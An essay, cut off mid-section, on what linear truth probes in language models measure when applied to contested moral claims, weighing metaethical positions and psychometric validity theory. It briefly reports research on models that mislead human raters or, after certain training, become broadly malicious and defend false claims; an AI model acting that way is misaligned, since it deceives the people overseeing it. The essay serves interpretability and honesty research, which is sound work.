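# What a truth probe measures when a language model is asked a contested moral question

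## Truth probes and the missing answer key

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as it processes a statement and returns a score for how true the model takes the statement to be. Researchers fit these probes on statements that nobody disputes, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The same probe can also score "It is wrong to eat meat," but it is much harder to say what that score measures. It could reflect the model's own view, the model's estimate of what people think, or some accident of the probe's construction. A contested moral question is one on which informed people persistently disagree, so there is no accepted set of correct answers to help decide between these explanations.

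### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, using that token and the ones before it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mostly with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Like most probe builders, they read the activation at the final full stop, because only that token's activation draws on the whole sentence.

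A linear probe boils those 4,096 numbers down to one:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The term w·x is calculated by multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results. Adding the constant b gives the total z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z to a number between 0 and 1, and a total of zero gives 0.5.

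Researchers usually find w and b with logistic regression, which adjusts them until statements labeled true score near 1 and statements labeled false score near 0. A cruder method, difference of means, works about as well. It sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. With either method, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as an activation moves along it.

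Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the true statements average (2, 1) while the false ones average (0, 2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives w = (2, −1), and setting b = −0.5 makes the probe's output 0.5 at the point halfway between the two averages. A new statement with activation (1.5, 1) then gets a total of 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82.

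The 0.82 doesn't mean that the model is 82% sure, because doubling w and b would turn it into 0.95 while leaving every statement on the same side of 0.5. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, warn that a sigmoid forces a raw score into the range of a probability without making it one. The probe also gives a score for any activation, including that of a sentence quite unlike the ones in the training set.

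### Reading a model that might mislead

Researchers hoped that truth probes would show what a model holds true when its output can't be trusted. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways the output could be unreliable. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may produce errors that the raters can't catch. If the model nonetheless computes internally whether a statement is true, a probe could detect this without relying on the output.

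Burns and colleagues tried this by opening prompts with a run of wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most of their models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while their probe on the same model held steady (82.1% before, 83.8% after). The result is encouraging, but a run of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the model may have been thrown off by the odd format rather than imitating the errors. The experiment shows that a probe can be steadier than the model's output, but it is weaker evidence that the model internally represents the right answer when it gives a wrong one.

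*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes one reason a system built to predict text might keep track of truth. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so tracking whether the surrounding text is true or false helps predict what comes next. A toy model with a single layer first memorized individual facts and then, over a longer stretch of training, learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line.

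The best-known evidence from full-sized models comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark built sets of short, plain statements about which city is in which country, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger, and fitted probes on the LLaMA-2 models. In the two larger models, probes fitted only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

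Shared wording does not explain this kind of transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated one of the transfer tests with a classifier that uses only the words. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the classifier scored 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, which is chance level, while the probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99. The probes were also not just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" the most probable country, and truth and probability are negatively correlated across the negated city statements (r = −0.63).

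Marks and Tegmark also added the probe's direction to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish words, and measured how far the model's answer shifted from FALSE toward TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels the false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction fitted on city statements and their negations reached 0.85. A direction from logistic regression on the same data reached only 0.33, even though the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. So the model uses something along these directions, but a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how closely its direction matches what the model uses.

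Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they did not establish that the probe detects truth. They deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, for which "true" and "commonly believed" get the same labels, as do several other properties. When they borrowed a more varied set of claims from earlier work, they removed every claim on which the human labelers had disagreed. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the probe was neither fitted nor tested on anything resembling a contested moral claim.

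### What the labels were doing

An answer key, the set of correct labels, supplies a probe's training data and also lets researchers discover that they have been looking for the wrong thing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. Researchers fitted linear probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello, to read off which squares held black stones and which held white. The probes did badly, with accuracy between 62% and 75%. Relabeling the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, raised accuracy to 99%. Because the researchers knew where the stones were, they could tell that the model had represented the board all along, in different terms from the ones they first tried.

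A truth probe is supposed to measure the model, but the labels in a factual answer key describe the world, so they only stand in for what the model has learned. This is reasonable for the location of Paris, which any capable model has surely learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that it is less reliable for "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false but may concern a city the model has never encountered. For "It is wrong to eat meat", there is no agreed fact to use as a label.

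Burns and colleagues fit their probes without labels. For each question, they wrote a "Yes" version and a "No" version, then searched for a direction along which the probabilities of the two versions add up to one and the smaller is close to zero. But they defined the task for questions with a "well-defined answer", and the method depends on that restriction because it pushes one probability toward zero, as if one of the two answers must be right. The search also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, they picked whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels, though an appendix sketches a way around this. They left questions whose answers "aren't clear-cut" to future work.

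### Four ways to have no answer

"There is no answer key" can mean quite different things, and what a good score would look like depends on which is meant.

The number of stars in the universe is either even or odd, setting aside disputes about what counts as a star, but nobody will ever know which. A model should therefore be undecided about the claim that the number is even, and a probe score near 0 or 1 for that claim would be a sign of a fault in the model or the probe.

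"Saul is thin", said of a man of middling build, is different because "thin" is vague, and weighing Saul more carefully won't settle whether he is thin. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers where vagueness comes from. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 52% favor a semantic account, on which the vagueness lies in the language, and 24% favor an epistemic account, on which there is a sharp boundary between thin and not thin that we have no means of finding. On the epistemic account, "Saul is thin" is either true or false but we can't find out which, as with the stars.

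A disputed claim may still have an answer. The same philosophers split 67% to 19% between atheism and theism, and whichever side is wrong seems to be wrong about a matter of fact. A confident probe score on this question is not a malfunction and might be correct, but no one can check it in a way that both sides would accept.

Some claims may be neither true nor false. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. Among philosophers who felt able to comment on whether it has a determinate truth value, 38% said yes, 29% said no, and the rest gave some other response. If it has none, a probe's score could not be right about the hypothesis, but it could still correctly indicate that the model treats the hypothesis as true.

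The sentence "It is wrong to eat meat" is hard to classify. Its truth depends partly on facts that are hard to establish, such as whether fish are conscious (65% of the philosophers lean toward saying that some are, 15% against). It also doesn't specify which animals' meat or in what circumstances. Even once all of that is settled, people still disagree, and whether their disagreement has an answer is itself disputed. Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, say it can have one. They make up 62% of the sample, against 26% for anti-realists. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the meat question has no factual answer. A probe builder can safely say that nobody has an answer key that all the disputants would accept.

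### Three readings of the same score

Suppose the probe returns 0.82 for "It is wrong to eat meat". The rest of this report considers three hypotheses about that score. More than one may partly explain a real score, so it helps to look for an observation that only one of them predicts.

On the **belief reading**, the score reflects the model's own acceptance of the claim, whatever it means for a model to accept a moral claim. If this reading is right, the score should correlate with how the model uses the claim elsewhere, even when the claim is unpopular. A model with a high score should defend the claim when challenged and apply it when planning a menu.

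Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran tests of this sort on false claims, mostly factual ones, with the model Llama 3.3 70B. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training the model to talk like a historical figure raised the scores of that figure's outdated beliefs by only 0.05, and when challenged ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), the model maintained them 14% of the time. A kind of training that leaves a model broadly malicious raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and that model maintained false claims 56% of the time. These two results fit the view that the probe measures belief, but score and conduct rise together only roughly. A more thorough method of character training raised scores by just 0.12, yet the resulting model defended its claims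 62% of the time.

On the **consensus reading**, the score reflects the model's estimate of what some group of people accept. Scores across many moral claims should then follow that group's opinions, even where the model argues for the opposite. The prediction therefore depends on which group is meant. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that 47% of US adults call having an abortion morally wrong, 34% the death penalty and 4% eating meat (another 41% find eating meat acceptable, and 54% say it isn't a moral issue). Among the philosophers, 75% consider capital punishment impermissible, between 40% and 45% say the same of eating meat, and 13% of abortion in the first trimester. The two surveys word their questions differently, but their orderings clearly differ. A probe that tracked American opinion would rank the wrongness of abortion highest of the three,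 and one that tracked philosophers would rank it lowest. A score of 0.82 for the meat claim would be odd as an estimate of either group's opinion.

On the **artifact reading**, the score reflects the probe's training data, wording, answer format or fitting method, so it should change when someone alters one of these and leaves the moral content alone. "It is wrong to eat meat" and "It is not permissible to eat meat" mean nearly the same thing, so a probe that measured belief or consensus should score them about the same, but an artifact could easily separate them. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored almost all the true negated statements as false and the false ones as true, despite near-perfect results on the plain statements. The problem was gone by the middle layers.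 The error was easy to spot because the city statements were labeled true or false. Someone who probed an early layer with moral sentences would see two conflicting scores for one opinion and have no answer key for deciding which, if either, to keep.

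## What a moral belief could be if moral facts are disputed

The belief reading assumes that a model could believe "It is wrong to eat meat". This is possible even if there are no moral facts, because someone can believe in a fact that doesn't exist. A skeptic about morality therefore can't conclude from the absence of moral facts alone that the 0.82 must come from something other than a belief.

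### Beliefs without facts

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning wood releases phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist. An instrument that read their beliefs perfectly would have given "Burning wood releases phlogiston" a high score, even though the claim is false. Similarly, moral beliefs could exist even if moral facts don't, and a belief probe only has to measure the beliefs accurately.

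J. L. Mackie, the best-known defender of this picture of morality, granted in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that thinking things wrong could go on "in just the same way whether there are objective values or not". He still thought the difference mattered, because objective values, if they exist, back up some of our moral concern, which otherwise has no backing. But a perfect belief probe would return the same scores either way, so the scores couldn't settle whether objective values exist.

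The argument assumes that thinking something is wrong is a kind of belief, which some philosophers reject. Pomona College's *Cognitivist Error Theory* (2021) explains that Mackie and A. J. Ayer both denied that there are objective values but disagreed about moral language. Mackie thought people use it to try to describe the world and fail, while Ayer thought they use it to express feelings rather than to describe anything.

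The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) sorts the main positions by their answers to two questions, whether moral claims purport to report facts and, if so, whether any are true. Moral realists say yes to both. Error theorists, such as Mackie, say that moral claims purport to report facts but that none are true. Non-cognitivists, such as Ayer, deny that moral claims purport to report facts. So only a non-cognitivist can use the skeptic's objection. An error theorist can't, because error theory holds that people have moral beliefs and that those beliefs are false.

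### What each position predicts

Even if a belief probe detected exactly what a model accepts, unaffected by quirks of wording or training data, its correct output for "It is wrong to eat meat" would depend on what it means to accept that claim.

For a moral realist, a moral belief is a belief that a certain fact holds. David Enoch defends a strong version of realism, "robust realism". Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, summarize it as the view that our moral judgments represent objective facts that don't reduce to non-moral ones. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, adds that we can't make an action right by agreeing that it is, any more than we could make a bomb safe that way. The belief and consensus readings are therefore clearly distinct. A model could believe that eating meat is wrong, know that most people disagree, and be correct on both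 counts.

Under error theory, the perfect probe should return the same score as under realism, but a high score would reveal a false belief. A model that believes error theory should score low on both "It is wrong to eat meat" and "It is morally permissible to eat meat", if "permissible" means a moral status of its own and not just the absence of wrongness. The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues would misrepresent this model's beliefs if someone used "wrong" and "permissible" as the two answers to a question, because it pushes the two answers toward opposite ends of the scale.

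Expressivism is the main modern form of non-cognitivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* contrasts saying that you dislike something, which is a report about yourself, with booing, which expresses the dislike without reporting it. Expressivists think that "It is wrong to eat meat" works more like the boo. Allan Gibbard first held that such a sentence expresses acceptance of a system of norms, and later that it expresses a kind of planning. Simon Blackburn, in his "quasi-realism", starts from attitudes alone and tries to explain why we are still entitled to talk as if moral claims were true or false.

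If the expressivist is right, a probe for ordinary beliefs should return no result for the meat claim. But real probes produce a number for any activation. For this claim, the number might reflect an attitude, if the model has one, or nothing of interest.

It is unclear what would show that a model has such an attitude. Many expressivists are motivational internalists, who think that anyone who sincerely judges an action wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Suppose a model has a high score for the meat claim but recommends steak whenever someone asks for dinner ideas. An internalist could apply the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that unmotivated people use "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, alluding to other people's value judgments without making one of their own. That is very close to the consensus reading of the model. However, many philosophers think that a depressed or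 weak-willed person can sincerely judge an action wrong and have no motivation to avoid it, so the steak recommendations would not be conclusive.

Relativists hold that moral truth depends on the standards or attitudes of some person or group. In a simple version, calling an action wrong means saying that one's society disapproves of it. A moral belief is then still a belief, but about attitudes, and the consensus reading becomes a special case of the belief reading. If the relevant society is the United States, where 4% of adults call eating meat morally wrong, a perfect probe on a well-informed model should return a score near 0 for the claim that eating meat is wrong. If the relevant attitudes are the speaker's own, the probe should return the model's confidence that it disapproves of eating meat.

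But it is unclear whose standards a language model would be using. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a problem raised by Haas and colleagues, that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) is more optimistic. It argues that values are "social objects", which a model learns from the society that produced its training text. It suggests that if a model doesn't classify "helping a friend spread fake news" as wrong, we might treat this as evidence of a real system of moral meaning instead of correcting it as an error. This argument is conceptual and has not been tested by experiment in the paper. I doubt it shows that models have moral beliefs, because an anthropologist can understand a society's idea of wrongness in detail without sharing any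 of its moral judgments.

Constructivists also think moral truth depends on us, but less directly. They start from commitments we already have and construct a point of view that makes those commitments explicit, such as that of a fully rational agent or an impartial spectator. If they are right, the perfect probe should return the model's confidence that eating meat is wrong from that point of view. That confidence could be far from public opinion, since actual people are neither fully rational nor impartial.

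| Position | What accepting "It is wrong to eat meat" amounts to | What a perfect belief probe should return | What would make the claim true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Believing that a moral fact holds | The model's confidence in the claim | The moral facts, whatever anyone thinks of them |
| Error theory | Believing that a moral fact holds, though there are none | The model's confidence in the claim | Nothing |
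| Expressivism | Disapproving, accepting a norm, or planning | No reading, unless "belief" includes such attitudes | Nothing in the ordinary sense; to call the claim true is to endorse it |
| Relativism (society) | Believing that a society disapproves | The model's confidence that the society disapproves | That society's attitudes |
| Relativism (speaker) | Believing that one disapproves | The model's confidence that it disapproves | The speaker's attitudes |
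| Constructivism | Believing that the constructed point of view condemns it | The model's confidence that it does | What that point of view requires |

Most philosophers think moral judgments are beliefs. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 69% accept or lean toward this view, called cognitivism, and 21% toward non-cognitivism. Cognitivism has slightly more support than moral realism (62%), as one would expect, because a cognitivist can deny that there are moral facts, as error theorists do. On a more detailed question that allowed several answers, 32% chose naturalist realism (moral facts are natural facts), 27% non-naturalism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. Philosophers split almost evenly on motivational internalism, the view that moral judgment is necessarily connected to motivation, with 41% for and 39% against. The survey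 didn't ask whether language models make moral judgments.

### The argument from disagreement

The case against moral facts also looks strongest on contested moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because one person thinks bad what another thinks good. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the modern version of this argument, which is that there is a great deal of moral disagreement and the best explanation for it is that there are no objective moral facts.

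The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* recounts Mackie's example of two cultures, one that approves of monogamy and one that does not. It seems far-fetched that only one of them has access to the moral facts about marriage. More likely, monogamy developed in one culture and not in the other for local reasons, and people's moral views followed.

Realists reply that people also disagree about matters where nobody doubts that there are facts. They attribute some moral disputes to disagreement about non-moral facts, such as whether fish can suffer. They attribute others to self-interest or emotion distorting people's judgment, or to the two sides meaning different things by the same words. Enoch (2009), in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism?*, examines many versions of the argument from disagreement and finds that some fail outright, others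 pose challenges that realists can meet, and a few are serious but rely little on disagreement. Enoch concludes that arguments from disagreement itself carry "almost no weight" against realism.

The monogamy example doesn't count against the belief reading, whoever is right about moral facts. Mackie explains where people's moral views come from, which assumes that they have some. A similar explanation probably applies to a language model, whose moral views, if it has any, come from its training text. This origin is a reason not to treat the probe's scores as evidence about what is right, but it leaves open whether they measure what the model believes.

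### If "true" adds nothing

Minimalists about truth think that calling a claim true is just a way of asserting it, so "It is true that stealing is wrong" adds nothing to "Stealing is wrong". If so, even an expressivist who condemns stealing can say it is true that stealing is wrong. Some minimalists also count any state of mind as a belief if we can express it with a sentence that is true or false in this undemanding sense. Moral judgments then count as beliefs, and the skeptic's objection seems to disappear.

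To measure beliefs, a probe builder needs a state inside the model that helps explain what the model does, and minimal belief doesn't supply one. A model that wrote "Eating meat is wrong" only because the user wanted to hear it would still have produced the kind of sentence that minimal belief requires. The philosopher James Dreier makes a related point, proposing that realists use truth and representation to explain our thought and talk, while anti-realists explain truth and representation by the way we talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on non-cognitivism notes that minimal versions of these notions probably won't explain much. The belief reading needs them to explain something, and so does latent variable realism, the view that a measured attribute exists independently of the measurement and causes the scores.

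Minimalism offers a useful check on the probe. The probe should give nearly the same score to "It is true that it is wrong to eat meat" and "It is wrong to eat meat", and a large difference would suggest an artifact. Realists should expect the same match, since they also think that each sentence is true if the other is, so the check can't show which theory of morality is right.

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) make the more radical argument that language models don't represent the world at all, and that truth for such a model is a matter of consensus, partly established by training on human ratings. If they are right, the consensus reading applies to "The city of Paris is in France" as much as to the meat claim. They acknowledge that the proposal needs further empirical support. Their proposal also makes the original question harder to state,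 because it would remove the contrast between what a model believes and what its trainers agree on.

### Moral claims inside arguments

Expressivists face a well-known difficulty, the Frege-Geach problem, which also suggests a way to test probes. The philosopher Peter Geach's example goes roughly like this:

1. If it is bad to torment the cat, it is bad to make your little brother torment it.
2. It is bad to torment the cat.
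3. So it is bad to make your little brother torment it.

The argument is plainly valid, but its validity is hard to explain if "it is bad to torment the cat" only expresses disapproval. The phrase can express disapproval in line 2, but it doesn't in line 1, which someone who loves tormenting cats could accept. It therefore seems to mean different things in the two lines, and an argument whose words change meaning partway through isn't valid. Cognitivists avoid this problem because, on their view, the phrase can describe the same supposed fact in both lines.

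Blackburn's early answer was that line 1 expresses a higher-order attitude, meaning an attitude about other attitudes. On this view, the speaker approves of letting disapproval of getting the brother to torment the cat follow from disapproval of tormenting it. Someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 but doesn't disapprove of getting the brother to do it has attitudes that clash. Critics reply that a clash of attitudes is not a logical contradiction.

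Gibbard gives a more systematic answer, representing a judgment by the combinations of facts and norms that it rules out. For example, fish may or may not be conscious, and a system of norms may forbid eating conscious animals or permit eating anything, which makes four combinations. "If fish are conscious, it is wrong to eat them" rules out the combination of conscious fish and permissive norms. "Fish are conscious" rules out both combinations in which they aren't. The only combination left is conscious fish and the norm against eating conscious animals, so it is wrong to eat fish. Someone who accepted both premises and denied the conclusion would have ruled out every combination.

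A probe builder could look for the same behavior in a model. Accepting "If it is wrong to eat meat, it is wrong to serve it to guests" doesn't require accepting that it is wrong to eat meat, so a model could reasonably have a high score for the conditional and a low score for the claim that eating meat is wrong. But if the conditional scores high and an argument then raises the score for the meat claim, the score for the claim that serving meat to guests is wrong should rise too. There would be no reason to expect this pattern from a probe that had merely picked up on disapproving vocabulary.

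Accepting a moral claim should even affect which factual claims a model accepts. Suppose a model accepts that George will do anything that is wrong. If it comes to accept that hitting Sam is wrong, it should expect George to hit Sam. The philosopher Cian Dorr used an argument of this kind against expressivists. If a moral judgment is only an attitude, as they hold, then changing one's mind about what George will do because of it looks like wishful thinking.

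Passing these tests would show that the state behind the score works in reasoning the way a belief does. It wouldn't refute expressivism, since a successful expressivist theory would predict the same behavior. Some philosophers worry that the closer expressivists come to solving the Frege-Geach problem, the less their view differs from cognitivism.

However, the model could still handle moral claims with a different kind of internal state than factual ones. A probe fitted on statements about cities detects, at best, factual acceptance. The same direction might not pick up the state used for moral claims, so a low score for the meat claim might only mean that the probe is measuring the wrong direction.

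### Three features and one score

Even if moral judgments are beliefs, they vary in more ways than one number can show. Smith (2009), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, a paper first published in 2002, separates how important someone judges an action to be from how confident they are in that judgment. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, sets out the three features that Smith distinguishes:

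- **Certitude** is how confident someone is in the judgment.
- **Importance** is how much they think is at stake.
- **Robustness** is how stable their confidence is when they learn something new.

A model's confidence in a moral judgment can differ from how much that judgment should weigh in its decisions. Suppose a model is 95% confident that it is wrong to be late for lunch with a friend and 30% confident that it is wrong to eat meat, but it treats eating meat, if wrong, as a hundred times as serious. A probe that tracked confidence would score lateness higher, while one that tracked weight in decisions would probably score eating meat higher, because multiplying confidence by seriousness (a crude way to combine them) gives 0.95 for lateness and 30 for meat.

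A perfect belief probe should track certitude. Importance would then have to be measured with separate sentences, such as "It is slightly wrong to eat meat" and "It is gravely wrong to eat meat", which fits the cognitivist view that a judgment of importance is a further belief. Robustness concerns how the score changes in response to relevant new information, so measuring it takes at least two readings, one before the model receives the information and one after.

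Models' moral judgments may not be very robust. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing on language models, warns that models' results on moral questionnaires don't necessarily imply stable moral beliefs. It cites work by Simmons showing that models adapt their moral justifications to the political identity mentioned in the prompt. A political label is not evidence about whether an action is wrong, so this change isn't learning. The model's judgment may be fragile, or the model may just be writing what it expects someone with that identity to say.

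Smith used the three features to argue against non-cognitivism. Desires seem to vary only in strength and in stability over time, so they have nothing that corresponds to the third feature. Lenman replies that a non-cognitivist can appeal to what an improved version of oneself would want, for instance a cleverer and fully informed one. On this account, my certitude that I should keep a promise is my confidence that my improved self would want me to keep it, and the importance is how strongly that self would want it. Lenman offers this only as a possible account, to show that Smith's challenge can be met. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues more generally that any non-cognitivist theory with a chance of solving the Frege-Geach problem can also solve Smith's. Critics have disputed both replies.

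On Lenman's account, a moral judgment combines a desire to do what an improved version of oneself would want with confidence about what that is. This confidence is an ordinary belief about a hypothetical person. So even though the theory is non-cognitivist, a belief probe would measure part of the moral judgment, but it would miss the desire.

### Rewriting the claim as a report

One way around these disputes is to replace the contested claim with a report that someone made it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for an AI system that would make honest predictions without pursuing goals. Its training data would mark most ordinary text as something a particular source said, so "Torture is wrong" would become "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'". Whether Agent A said this doesn't depend on the status of morality, so realists,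 error theorists and expressivists can all agree on the answer. So far the proposal lists requirements for this conversion step but doesn't provide a working algorithm.

Reports are useful for testing a probe because we can check whether a particular person said that eating meat is wrong, or how many people in a survey did. But using reports changes the question. A high score for "Agent A says that it is wrong to eat meat" is evidence that the model represents A as having said so, and the model could do that with certainty whether it accepts or rejects A's view. The score may not even show what A believes, since people sometimes say things they don't mean. A relativist who takes A's society as the standard might not mind the change much, because reports from enough people would be direct evidence of what is wrong in that society. For a realist, the new question leaves out the disputed one,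 which is whether eating meat is in fact wrong.

Bengio and colleagues want their system to learn more than what people say, so whenever the data contain "A wrote x", the system must consider "x is true" as a possible explanation and assign it a probability. They assume that such hypotheses will usually be the preferred explanations, because a single fact can explain what many different sources say. This is plausible for the location of Paris but much less clear for moral claims, because Mackie's account of monogamy is also a single explanation for what many people say, and it needs no moral fact. Bengio and colleagues accept that their system isn't guaranteed to reach the moral truth, if there is one, and they limit their claims of accuracy to statements that are definitely true or false.

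## What would make the score a valid measure of belief

Psychologists have long measured attributes that they cannot check directly. For example, nobody can look up how anxious a student really is and compare it with the student's score on an anxiety questionnaire. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the attribute its users say it measures. Psychologists still disagree about what it requires, and someone who wants to defend interpreting the score of 0.82 as a measure of belief would have to do quite different things under each of their three main answers.

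### A network of expected relations

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed attributes that no available criterion is good enough to define. They advised testers to work out what such an attribute should and shouldn't be related to, and then check.

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an imaginary test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would be upset too. In further imaginary results, X correlates 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. Anxiety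 explains these results together better than ambition does. Cronbach and Meehl call a system of expected relations like this a "nomological network".

If the score measures belief, we might expect a model with a high score for "It is wrong to eat meat" to tend to suggest vegetarian dinners, and its score to fall if it comes to accept a good argument for eating meat. We should also specify what the score should be unrelated to, such as the length of the sentence.

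A correlation can also be too high. Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of an intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because it would seem to measure age. Similarly, a probe whose moral scores matched opinion polls almost perfectly would seem to measure public opinion, unless there were independent evidence that the model shares the public's views.

One weakness of this approach is that a failed expectation doesn't show what went wrong. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledge that if two tests of the same attribute fail to correlate, either test could be bad, or the idea of the attribute could be confused. Suppose a model scores high on the meat claim and recommends steak. The probe may be wrong, menu suggestions may be a poor sign of moral belief, or the model may have no settled moral belief.

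Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer to show how a measure can become more trustworthy than the standard it was first checked against. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot, and later trusted them over touch because the readings were more regular and a theory of heat explained them. A truth probe could likewise become more trustworthy than the labels used to fit it. But no comparably developed theory explains how a language model arrives at a moral judgment, so it would be premature to trust a probe's moral score over those labels.

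The more recent *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes moving away from nomological networks and judging theories by how well they explain things. Researchers would then compare the belief, consensus and artifact readings as explanations of the same scores, which seems better than counting the correlations that fit a favorite reading.

### What someone wants to do with the score

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), counts the social consequences of using a score as part of the score's validity. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, quotes Messick's earlier definition of validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on a score. Michael Kane's related account asks testers to write out the argument that leads from the score to their conclusion and to check each step.

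The argument needed to support the 0.82 score depends on what someone concludes from it. A developer might only want to know whether a round of training has changed the model's view of eating meat. For that, changes in the score must reflect changes in the view, but 0.82 needn't mean anything in itself. A journalist who writes that the model "believes eating meat is wrong" also needs evidence against the consensus reading. Someone who takes the score as moral advice also has to assume that the model is a good judge of morality, which no experiment on the probe could show.

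*Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) traces the controversy over the word "validity" to a disagreement about whether validity belongs to the test itself or, as Messick and Kane hold, to the conclusions people draw from it.

### Belief as the cause of the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give the simplest account of this second kind in *The Concept of Validity*. They say a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid because changes in temperature make the mercury expand and contract.

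On this account, a test can be valid even if nobody has evidence that it is. Gathering that evidence is called validation, and Larroulet Philippi compares the difference between validity and validation to the difference between a true belief and a justified one. So the score of 0.82 could measure a moral belief even if nobody ever shows that it does.

A probe's score is computed from an activation, so anything that moves the activation along the probe's direction will change the score. Treating the score as a measure of belief therefore requires evidence that the activation moves this way when what the model accepts changes. Other changes can move it too. For example, in the early layers that Poulis and colleagues studied, adding "not" to a statement was enough to reverse the probe's classifications.

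Larroulet Philippi's main objection is that the causal account leaves open how much of the variation in scores the attribute must cause. If the attribute must cause all of it, even the best intelligence test is invalid, because mood and motivation also affect the results. If causing some of it is enough, far too many tests are valid. Intelligence probably has a small effect on income in some societies, and income affects how often people go on vacation, so a survey of vacation travel would be a valid intelligence test. The lenient version also doesn't help us choose between the three readings of the 0.82, because if belief, consensus and wording all had some effect on the score, the probe would be a valid measure of all three.

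Defenders of the causal account can reply that "valid" doesn't mean "good", and that the travel survey is a valid but terrible intelligence test. Larroulet Philippi thinks this invites confusion, because researchers use "valid" to approve a test. Critics of a biased test would have to call it valid while explaining why nobody should rely on it.

A threshold between the two extremes doesn't solve the problem either, because different purposes need different thresholds. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale may be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than another. But it includes questions about sleep, so a sleeping pill could improve patients' scores without affecting their depression. A truth probe could have a similar flaw if a training method made a model write more emphatically and emphasis pushed activations along the probe's direction. The scores would rise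 even if the model's beliefs stayed the same, so the probe would be a bad way to judge that training method, even if it sorted facts from falsehoods well.

The three accounts can be combined fairly easily, despite the dispute. The causal account is the clearest statement of the belief reading, provided it also specifies how much belief must contribute to the score. A reasonable version is that differences in what the model accepts cause most of the differences in its moral scores, while wording and public opinion have little effect of their own. Cronbach and Meehl's network is a way to gather evidence for this, and Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence is good enough for a particular use.

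### Whether anything lies behind the score

The causal account requires the attribute to exist. A year earlier, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), had asked what psychologists commit themselves to when they explain test results by a latent variable, meaning an attribute that they infer from the scores and can't observe directly. They compare three views:

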